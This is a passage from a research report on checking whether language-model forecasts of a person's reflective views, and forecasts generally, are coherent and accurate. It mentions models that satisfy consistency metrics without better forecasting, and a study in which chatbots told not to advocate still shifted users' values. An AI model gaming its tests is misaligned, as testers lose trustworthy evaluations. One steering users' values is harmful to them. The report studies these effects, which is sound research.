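where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Apart from the reward and γ, this is the law of iterated expectations. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides, and it can be estimated from recorded experience. The value error, which is how far an estimate is from the true value, usually can't be measured, just as we can't measure the error of a depth 3 forecast.

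Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed two ways that value estimates can be far off while their Bellman error is small. In one, every estimate is too high by the same amount, so the excess appears on both sides of the Bellman equation and mostly cancels. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, estimates that are all too high by 1 have a Bellman error of 0.01. Forecasts about Ana have no discount factor, so a shared error cancels completely, as the 0.75 difference between the high and low forecasters did.

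The other problem is missing data. Their simplest example has two situations and no reward anywhere, so both true values are zero. The records contain only the step from the first situation to the second. Estimates of 99 for the first and 100 for the second satisfy the equation, since 99 = 0.99 × 100, and nothing in the records contradicts the 100. Infinitely many other wrong pairs also satisfy it. Ana's decades are similarly unrecorded, so a model can give any figure for them and adjust the earlier forecasts to match.

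The Bellman equation has a unique solution when it holds in every situation that matters, because the rewards observed along the way determine the values. Ana's case has no such rewards. Only her final answer could determine the forecasts, and nobody observes it, so even forecasts that are coherent across every possible history would not be unique.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained value estimates on a million recorded steps of the behaviour they were evaluating. The method that directly minimised the Bellman error achieved the smallest Bellman error, but its estimates were further from the true values than those of an iterative method.

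### What the no-drift requirement rules out

A tester can exclude both the high and the low forecaster by also requiring that Ana's own credence shouldn't drift and that decades with full information would settle the question for her. Her chance of a final yes must then equal her present credence of 0.30, so the forecasts of 0.885 and 0.135 both fail. The added requirements exclude them by tying the unobservable forecast to an observed fact, Ana's answer today.

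A test that requires the forecast to match Ana's present credence fails any model that predicts reflection will change her mind in a particular direction. Suppose the facts about deaths on the waiting list would persuade most people who start where Ana starts, and the right forecast is 0.80. The test then rejects the accurate model and passes one that copies her present credence. Yet one of the main reasons to ask what she would think later is that she may be predictably mistaken today.

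One compromise lets Ana's expected credence move by a limited amount. The table shows which forecasts of a final yes each requirement allows, assuming as before that she says yes only if her credence is above 0.50.

| Requirement | Reflection settles the question | Reflection may leave her undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Only the forecaster is coherent | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Her expected credence moves by at most 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0 to just below 0.80 |
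| Her expected credence does not move | 0.30 | 0 to just below 0.60 |

The right-hand column shows that even the strictest requirement doesn't always exclude the low forecaster. Ana might have a 0.135 chance of ending at a credence of 0.60 and otherwise end at about 0.25. Her average would still be 0.30, with no drift.

If reflection settles the question, a tester has to limit how far people can move to less than 0.585 to reject the high forecast and less than 0.165 to reject the low one. The limit has to come from somewhere other than the forecasts. The deliberative poll that Wali and Tayyab used moved real voters' average hostility to the other party by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit that small would reject almost every interesting forecast. A tester who used it would also be assuming that people move about as little over decades as they did in one event, which we don't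 know.

### Which coherent answer a search finds

If many sets of answers are coherent, something other than coherence must determine which one a coherence-based method selects. Researchers have seen this happen when they used coherence to find out what a language model "knows" without supplying any correct answers.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe, which is a simple formula, turns the numbers the model computes internally for each version into a probability that the version is true. Training adjusts the probe to make this penalty small:

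(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)².

The first term is the negation check. A probe that answers 0.50 to everything would pass it, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. The 0.50 probe has a penalty of 0.25, and a probe that gives 1 to one version and 0 to the other has none.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this penalty can't pick out the truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, a probe can give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the penalty are then zero, the best possible score. They also proved that, under a symmetrical version of the penalty, reversing any probe's verdicts on any chosen set of questions leaves its score unchanged.

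These proofs show that useless probes can get a perfect score, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds, using models from 2023 or earlier. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many learned to detect the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice, on each review, the probes detected her opinion. In a third experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave the answer she would have given about a new company, although the prompt did not state that answer.

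The problem in the experiments with Alice resembles forecasting the wrong person. A language model has to represent the views of many people and groups to predict what they write, and each set of views may be consistent. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that further consistency conditions would help, because another person's beliefs can satisfy them too. Similarly, a coherent set of forecasts labelled "Ana" may really describe an average survey respondent or a moral philosopher. Farquhar and colleagues also cautioned that the probe in their second experiment may have detected only whether the last word of the prompt matched the word Alice had used, rather than her opinion.

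Later work made coherence much more useful but did not remove the problem. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for a set of labels in which the model could easily predict each label from all the others, subject to simple logical checks. Without these checks, the search almost always gave every item the same label on one task, because identical labels are also easy to predict. Models trained on the resulting labels judged solutions to maths problems with 77.0 per cent accuracy, against 78.1 for models trained on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0.

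They then built a task on which the method should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". The method did no better than guessing. It could find only concepts already salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it understands the task, and poetic quality has no particular connection to the sun.

A forecast about one person can be coherent and still miss a belief that their view depends on. Suppose Ana's view of kidney sales depends on an unusual conviction, such as that nobody should accept money for anything they would also do for a sister. The most coherent set of opinions a model can build for her will probably leave this conviction out, because few people in the model's training data hold it.

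Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a small example of how this can happen in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint probability under the model. Suppose 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The rest choose mustard or something else for burgers and ketchup or something else for chips, with 17.5 per cent choosing each of the four combinations. Mustard is then more common than mayonnaise on burgers (35 per cent against 30), and ketchup is likewise more common on chips. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent set of answers, because it is the most common combination.

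They also prove a lower bound on the accuracy of such methods, which weakens as the model's expectations move away from the source of the true answers. They stress that this is a worst-case result and doesn't show that coherence beats other methods. For Ana, the source would be her own decades of reflection, so nobody can measure how far the model's expectations are from it. In their experiments on maths problems, some early runs settled into answers that were highly coherent but mostly wrong. Drawing half of the new answers from the model's original behaviour reduced this problem, so here too an anchor helped in a way that coherence couldn't.

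Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for moral questions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, applying contrast-consistent search and a range of related methods to deliberately difficult data. When prompts stated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning rather than by truth.

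Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. A good method should assign high confidence to the maths and low confidence to the politics, but the methods they tested assigned about the same to both. They note that the mixture was artificial, and they used models from 2024 that answered without reasoning first. Still, the question of kidney sales is closer to the political claims than to the maths, and nobody has an answer key that would reveal the failure, a problem they call the threat of silent failure.

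### A correct forecast of the wrong process

A forecast can also be coherent and accurate and still not tell us what Ana would endorse on reflection. Suppose that for the next twenty years she will have weekly talks with a charming man who buys kidneys. A forecaster who knows this gives her a 0.95 chance of saying yes in the end, and it is right. The forecast passes all four tests, because they allow the person to be gullible, but it predicts the effect of a sales campaign rather than the effect of reflection.

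The influence need not be deliberate. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Each participant advised on three dilemmas, one after another. Before advising on the second, three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and a control group read a fixed summary of the considerations written by the same models. The models had instructions to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

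After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well descriptions of people with different values matched them. Compared with the control group, those who had talked with a model shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) toward personal values, such as ambition and independence, and away from social ones, such as security and concern for others. Most of the shift came from values related to achievement and power, and the three models moved people in much the same direction. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so part of the effect may come from spending more time on the dilemma.

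By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without a model, the groups no longer differed detectably. The timing of a depth 1 test therefore matters. If Ana's evening with the best arguments includes a long conversation with a language model, her answer that night may reflect a shift that is gone by morning. A forecaster that predicts the shift would still get a good Brier score for that night's answer. We can ask her again a week later to see which answer persists. Nobody knows whether the effects of thousands of such conversations over decades would cancel out or accumulate.

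Asking Ana whether she trusts the process may not help much. In this experiment, participants liked all three models, and their ratings of the models did not significantly predict whose values shifted, though a sample of this size could have missed a modest link. A better check is to forecast her answer under several very different processes, such as reading alone, talking with friends who disagree, and talking with a model, and see whether the forecast depends on the process.

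### Coherent people with terrible values

A passed test leaves open whether someone who has reflected well is right. Qiu and colleagues link coherence to reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements support each other. Philosophers have long argued over how much that support is worth.

Allan Gibbard discussed the most famous example in 1999, while criticising Christine Korsgaard's attempt to derive morality from consistency in a person's own choices. He imagined a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, and whose beliefs and aims fit together perfectly. More reflection would not change his mind, since he has no inconsistency to discover. If a person's reasons depend only on the coherence of their own outlook, this Caligula has good reason to torture people, which most of us find hard to accept.

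Sharon Street accepts that a fully coherent person who valued cruelty could have reason to be cruel, because she holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. In a 2009 paper, she argued that such examples mislead us because we tend to picture an ordinary human being with one horrible wish. Real people, including the historical Caligula, care about many things that conflict with cruelty, so they are almost certainly not coherent in the way the example requires. A being whose entire outlook supported cruelty would be so unlike anyone we know that our intuitions about it are a poor guide. We would also still have all our own reasons to stop it.

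Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a related objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagined someone who starts out confident that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He follows the method without a mistake, adjusting his principles and other judgements to fit, and still holds the belief at the end. They concluded that his belief isn't reasonable, so following the method isn't enough to make a moral belief reasonable. One could require people to begin only from judgements they are justified in holding, but then much of the justification for their final beliefs would come from those starting judgements and not from the method.

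A forecaster that gives this man a 0.99 chance of keeping his belief passes every test in this report, including the requirement that his own credence not drift. A forecast tied to someone's current views is only as good as those views.

How much the soundness of Ana's starting judgements matters depends on how the forecast is used. If a hospital wants to know whether she would later regret signing a document about her own organs, it needs her view, and Street's position is enough to justify relying on it. If a government wants to treat her predicted opinion as evidence that kidney sales should be legal, it also needs a reason to think her starting judgements were sound.

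## Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

The coin-tosser and the forecaster that ascribes its own opinion to everyone are coherent and useless, but nobody would build either on purpose. Someone choosing among real models needs to know whether the coherent ones also tend to be accurate. The dominance theorem is only a weak reason to expect this. It shows that any incoherent set of forecasts has a slightly better coherent alternative, but real models differ in accuracy by much more than that. Finding out requires experiments that use questions whose answers eventually became known.

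### Chess engines and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues developed consistency checks for models that perform better than anyone who could evaluate them. When a chess player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning, but the engine Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05, on its scale from −1 to 1, after 6.3 per cent of these forced moves. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions, which makes it a stronger player, cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so strength and coherence rose together within this one engine. They found no such pattern across engines of different designs, and concluded that consistency does not necessarily go with the usual measures of performance.

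The same study compared two language models from 2023, GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4's forecasts showed large violations of negation on 10.9 per cent of question pairs, compared with 52.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. The improvement on Bayes' rule was much smaller, from 68.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 58.8 per cent for GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues could not check whether GPT-4's forecasts were also more accurate, because most of their questions would not resolve until 2025 or later.

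In their third experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each criminal record worse or better and asked again. In 5 per cent of cases the model refused bail at first and granted it once the record was worse. The model contradicted itself much more often in other experiments, and Fluri and colleagues think it did better here because a handful of features described each suspect, so it could apply a simple rule. A simple rule is easy to apply consistently even if it is a bad one. Similarly, a forecaster that considers only Ana's age, religion and party may look very coherent whether or not its predictions are accurate.

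### Ten checks against known outcomes

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* directly compared forecasters' coherence with their accuracy. It used 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the training data of every model tested had ended. Each of the ten checks used 200 sets of linked questions built from the website questions and 300 built from the news questions. Eight models answered them, with and without reasoning first: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. Because of cost, o1-preview answered only 50 sets per check. The analysis left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, since including very poor forecasters would have made the link between coherence and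 accuracy look stronger.

The table gives the correlation, across forecasters, between the average size of a forecaster's violations and their Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that less coherent forecasters were reliably less accurate, and one near 0 means that coherence did not predict accuracy.

| Check | Websites, arbitrage | Websites, frequentist | News, arbitrage | News, frequentist |
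|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Two conditions in a row | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| "Both" within its limits | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| "Either" as the first plus only the second | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Implication (an event is never likelier than one it implies) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
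| "Either" within its limits | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| "Both" plus "either" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The check on conditional probability did best. For Ana, it multiplies the chance that she says yes tonight (0.35) by the chance that she says yes after decades if she said yes tonight (0.88), then compares the product (0.31) with the model's direct forecast of the chance that she says yes both times. It takes only three questions, so it is worth adding to the tests already described.

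The expected evidence check correlated weakly with accuracy in three of four comparisons. This is a problem because splitting a forecast over one argument is exactly this check, and building a long forecast from short steps uses the same law. With the arbitrage measure, its correlation with the Brier score was 0.20 for the website questions and −0.11 for the news questions. With the frequentist measure, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.06. Both measures use the same forecasts, so how well expected evidence seems to predict accuracy depends heavily on how one measures violations and where the questions come from.

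Hedging may explain part of the pattern. Three checks catch a model that answers 0.50 to everything, namely the two on conditional probabilities and the one that adds the probabilities of "the first" and "only the second". These three have the highest arbitrage correlations on the news questions. A model that stays close to 0.50 also gets a Brier score near 0.25, so the checks could track accuracy by catching forecasters that hedge. The website questions fit this explanation less well, since the adding check has a correlation of only 0.20 there.

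These correlations are based on at most sixteen forecasters, eight models in two modes each. With sixteen, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.78 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.92, and −0.33 to 0.63 for a correlation of 0.20. The true uncertainty is wider, because three of the eight models are different sizes of the same Llama model. The 0.92 is also the highest of forty correlations, so it is more likely than the others to be partly luck.

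The paper raises the most important caveat, that better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. Error rate on the MMLU test of college-level knowledge, a general measure of ability, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The aggregate consistency scores correlated with them somewhat more strongly on the arbitrage measure (0.62 and 0.49) and clearly more strongly on the frequentist one (0.85 and 0.66). If ability and coherence correlate with each other at 0.6, holding ability fixed would lower the arbitrage measure's correlation on the website questions from 0.62 to about 0.43. Sixteen forecasters are too few to show that this remaining link is real. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues, which found little or no correlation between answering reworded factual questions alike and answering them correctly.

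### Current models and exact answers

Comparing answers within one model avoids the problem that some models are better at everything. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) does this with seven current models and questions whose correct probabilities can be calculated. In one question, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful, and right 85 per cent of the time, or careless, and right 55 per cent of the time, and a table gives the past record of some of them. The model gives five probabilities in separate conversations: that the plant will close, that a particular newspaper is careful, that it is careless, that the plant will close if the newspaper is careful, and that it will close if the newspaper is careless. The correct values are 0.307, 0.258, 0.742, 0.114 and 0.374, which are coherent because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

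This is the same sum as when Ana's forecast was split over one argument, with the newspaper's reliability in place of her reaction. Potash measured the gap between the direct and implied answers in log-odds, where a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. He also measured the direct answer's error against the truth in log-odds.

| Model | Average gap | Average error | Correlation between gap and error |
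|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Within every model, answers with larger gaps had larger errors. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were between 2.2 and 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less. Potash points out that part of this is unavoidable, because direct and implied answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Difficulty probably explains some of the rest, since a hard question can make every answer less accurate.

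A large gap suggests that an answer is wrong, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that it is right. GPT-6.1 Sol had an average gap of 0.08 and an average error of 0.34, so most of its error did not show up in the coherence test. Even answers with gaps of 0.1 or less were wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, depending on the model. Some of this error comes from how Potash built the questions. Many describe the sources only in words, so a model can reason correctly and still be wrong because it takes "usually" to mean 80 per cent when the hidden figure is 70.

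A gap between a model's direct answer and the one implied by its other answers also doesn't show which to keep. Among badly incoherent answers, the implied figure was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time for Gemini but only 28 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku. If a model gives Ana 0.60 directly and 0.48 by way of an argument, a tester would need to know which kind of answer is usually more accurate for that model, and she could learn this only from questions with known answers.

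The models did worst on the questions that resemble Ana's case, where the evidence is a description with no probabilities. When the text stated every number and the question was a plain calculation, no model's average gap was above 0.055. When the evidence came in words and the claim had several linked parts, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for probabilities of events in stock returns and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee from the answers. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could raise this measure of incoherence tenfold. A model's score on short, tidy questions may therefore be a poor guide to its coherence when the prompt includes two pages on Ana's life.

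If coherence tracks accuracy even loosely, giving more weight to coherent forecasters might improve a combined forecast. Karvetski and colleagues tried this in 2013, weighting human judges by how well their probabilities fitted together. Suppose one model has an average gap of 0.08 and gives Ana 0.60, and another has a gap of 0.26 and gives her 0.40. Weights in inverse proportion to the gaps would be 0.76 and 0.24, and the combined forecast would be about 0.55. This method is crude. In the table, Gemini and GLM have the same average gap and would get the same weight, although Gemini's error was nearly twice as large.

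### Drift and accuracy

A study by He and colleagues looked for a link between accuracy and drift in models' beliefs about future events, contested opinions and conference papers. The contested opinions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. When a model reasoned alone, the slope of belief change on starting belief was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. All three exceptions were in paper review, under a prompt meant to increase the slope by telling the model to argue only for its existing view.

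They then compared the absolute size of each set-up's slope with its Brier score. Among models reasoning alone about future events, a slope of zero was associated with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 with one worse than 0.25. The association remained after they controlled for domain, model, prompt and way of reasoning. But always answering 0.50 would have scored 0.25 and beaten many of these set-ups, so the result describes differences among poor forecasters that had no new evidence to work with.

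Such drift can make forecasts less accurate. He and colleagues measured the slope for each step of reasoning, so its effect compounds. Suppose a model's first forecasts are well calibrated, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a slope of 0.04 pushes them away from their average at each of ten steps. They end 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.48, times as far from the average as they began, which worsens the expected Brier score by (0.48 × 0.2)², or about 0.009. But if the first forecasts had been too cautious, the same push would have brought them closer to the truth, and the drift would show a flaw in those forecasts rather than in the reasoning.

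The result for paper review matters most for Ana, because accepting a paper is a judgement rather than a prediction of an event. He and colleagues claim in a figure caption that the correlation is positive in every set-up, but they concede in their limitations that they did not demonstrate the link for paper review. They attribute this to noise in conference decisions. When two committees independently judged the same papers at another conference in 2021, their decisions correlated at only 0.58. Noisy decisions would hide a real link, but the data would look much the same if there were none. The average slope for paper review was 0.086, closer to the 0.103 for the Reddit questions than to the 0.037 for future events. The Reddit questions resemble kidney sales most closely, but nobody has correct answers to them, so the drift was largest where its harm to accuracy could not be measured.

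### Making a model coherent

If incoherent forecasts tend to be worse, making them coherent might improve them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tested this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model about a question and some logically related ones, finds the prices that would give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit, and uses them as the new forecasts. The new forecasts can still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to a question, 0.60 to a rewording of it and 0.70 to a rewording of the rewording. Correcting the first against the second gives about 0.55, and correcting the second against the third gives about 0.65, so the new forecasts for the first two questions still disagree.

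With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the system became more coherent on whichever check it used for the correction, and repeating the correction helped further. The gains were largest for negation and smallest for expected evidence. But coherence on other checks did not reliably improve, and neither did accuracy. A correction for negation compromises between the forecasts for a question and its negation, so if one of them was right, the correction makes it less accurate.

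Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to stop their probabilities drifting when they answer the same question repeatedly. They measured this drift by asking a model a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view, and recording the probability it gave each option. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The model was not more accurate after they settled. On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 picked the right option 78 per cent of the time when asked once, but only 50 per cent of the time when its answer was taken from a long sequence. Giving it a few of its own independent answers first brought accuracy back to 78 per cent.

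Kim and colleagues' training penalised any difference between the model's early and late probabilities, treating the late ones as the target. This drift fell sharply, and accuracy was maintained. With five starting answers, the trained Llama's Brier scores were 9, 4 and 4 per cent better on three tests than those of the original model asked once. With one starting answer, they were 11 per cent better on the first test, 20 per cent worse on the second and 2 per cent worse on the third. The researchers conclude that removing drift does not consistently improve calibration, because it is necessary for good probabilities but not sufficient. They add that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true.

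The choice of training target matters for a forecast about reflection. The model gave Ana 0.60 before the simulated evenings and 0.72 on average after them. Training of this kind would raise the opening forecast to 0.72, and the drift test would then find no drift. That is an improvement if the evenings contained good reasons the model had first neglected. But if the model had written too many evenings that went well for kidney sales, training would build that bias into its first answer and remove the evidence of it. A model trained instead to answer 0.60 after every evening would also pass the test.

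### When outcomes help

The largest gain in accuracy came from a method that used real outcomes as well as coherence. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had one model expand each question into a cluster by adding its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one had to happen, and a series of events in which each implied the next. GPT-5.1, which could search the news, forecast every question in the cluster and explained its reasons. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to read the whole cluster and revise every forecast. The training gave about equal weight to a good Brier score on resolved questions, consistency within each cluster, and closeness to the original forecasts.

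They tested the method on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The Brier score improved by 9.3 per cent, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the coherence violations shrank by 82 to 90 per cent.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes and consistency | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten repeated answers | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
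| Untrained language model that reconciles the cluster | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of these methods produced perfectly consistent forecasts, and one of them made accuracy worse. Averaging ten answers removed less than half of the violations but improved accuracy more than twice as much as perfect consistency did. Yuan and colleagues also trained a version that did not see GPT-5.1's reasons, and it gained only 2.7 per cent, about the same as the gain from moving to the nearest consistent forecasts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from weighing the reasons behind several related forecasts, and the contradictions are mainly useful for finding forecasts whose reasons need weighing.

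The method's first ingredient can't be used for Ana at depth 3, because there are no outcomes to train on. The other two require consistent forecasts that stay close to the original ones, which is nearly the same as the third row of the table. Averaging repeated answers also needs no outcomes, and on this evidence it is the better use of effort, although it can't correct an error that all ten answers share.

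Training a model for accuracy can also make its forecasts more coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results on the ten checks before and after reinforcement learning turned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, into a specialised forecaster. Average arbitrage violations fell by 75 per cent on the check for "both", by 67 per cent on implication and by 33 per cent on rewording, though negation got worse. This fits the caveat that better forecasters are better at both accuracy and coherence, and it suggests that improving accuracy at least sometimes improves coherence. If the influence ran only in that direction, enforcing coherence would not make forecasts more accurate.

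*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several other attempts to train models for coherent probabilities, and proposes replacing a list of separate checks with one continuous penalty based on a theorem about rational choice. A broader penalty is harder to satisfy by a trick, but it would still not exclude a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent but no more accurate than coin tosses.

### Holding some tests back

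*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model trained to do well on consistency metrics may learn to satisfy them without getting better at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues saw an early sign of this when prompting for one check didn't improve results on the others. It therefore makes sense to keep some tests out of training and judge the model on those.

A tester should hold back whole kinds of test as well as individual questions. Yuan and colleagues tested on new questions, but these were related to each other in the same three ways as the training questions, so we can't tell from their figures whether the model would also respect conditional probabilities. A tester could, for instance, train on negation, rewording and drift, and reserve conditional probability, agreement between depths and the order of the arguments. She should also reserve some topics, because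 a model could learn to be careful only about the topics it was trained on, such as kidneys.

Suppose the model fails 40 per cent of both the trained and the reserved tests before training. If it afterwards fails 5 per cent of the trained tests but 38 per cent of the reserved ones, it has learned only the tests it was trained on. If the reserved failures fall to 15 per cent as well, something more general has changed. With 200 reserved tests before and after, the standard error of the change is about 5 percentage points, so a fall from 40 to 38 per cent is indistinguishable from noise.

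A reserved test is no longer reserved once it affects a decision. Someone who tries six prompts and keeps the one with the best reserved score is slowly training on that test. The tester can avoid this by using each reserved test once or by writing new ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* suggests having a second model generate checks that it predicts the first will fail. The tester should also confirm that the trained model still responds to the facts, by replacing Ana's description with the campaigning nun's, because ignoring the facts is one of the easiest ways to become coherent.

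The most valuable data to hold out from training is a set of real answers, which the tester can collect at depth 1 from Ana and a few hundred other people. If training improves the results of every coherence test but leaves the Brier score on those people's answers unchanged, the added coherence did not make the forecasts more accurate at depth 1, the only depth where the tester can check.

### From summer questions to decades

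All four tests apply unchanged at any depth of reflection. The law of iterated expectations holds for a forecast about tomorrow and for one about the next forty years, and a violation proves an error in both cases. The correlation between coherence and accuracy, however, is only an empirical finding. Researchers have observed it on questions that resolved within months and on calculated probabilities, but no one has observed it for what people would endorse after decades of reflection.

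The link between coherence and accuracy could easily weaken with distance. Suppose a model's Brier score is the sum of two parts, one from errors that make its forecasts contradict each other and one from errors that all its forecasts share. Coherence tests detect only the first part. If the first part varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the second varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.005, the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score is 0.010/√(0.010² + 0.005²), or 0.89. If the second standard deviation is 0.050 instead, the correlation falls to 0.20, although the models are as coherent as before.

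There is reason to think that shared errors do grow this way. A model's training data covers many elections and their results, so training would correct a forecaster that was wrong about all of them in the same direction. The data contains no reports of what people concluded after decades with full information. The high and low forecasters agreed completely about Ana's evening but differed by 0.75 about her final view, and nothing in any model's training would favor one over the other.

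*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* was released with 3,000 sets of linked questions, built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once those resolve, anyone can check whether the models that were coherent about them in 2024 were also more accurate over the four years. The questions are about public events, so the result will be more relevant to whether coherence predicts accuracy over long periods than to whether it does so for judgements of value.

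A tester can measure the link between coherence and accuracy for reflection itself at depth 1. Comparing models would take about 29 of them to detect a true correlation of 0.5 with 80 per cent power, so it is easier to work within one model. The tester collects 2,000 forecasts for people who then actually spend an evening with the arguments, splits each forecast over one argument, and sorts the people by the size of the gap between the original forecast and the recombined one. Suppose the half with small gaps has a Brier score of 0.20, the half with large gaps has 0.23, and single squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The difference is then more than three standard errors.

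She should compare people whose forecasts are similar. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.50 has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and one of 0.05 has an expected score of about 0.05, so a group with more forecasts near the middle would look less accurate even if its forecasts were just as good. Repeating the exercise a year later with the people who kept studying would give a second point, at depth 2. If the difference between the halves shrank from 0.03 to 0.01 over that year, there would be little reason to expect a difference at depth 3. If it held steady, the case for relying on coherence over decades would be somewhat better, though it would rest on two points and a long extrapolation.
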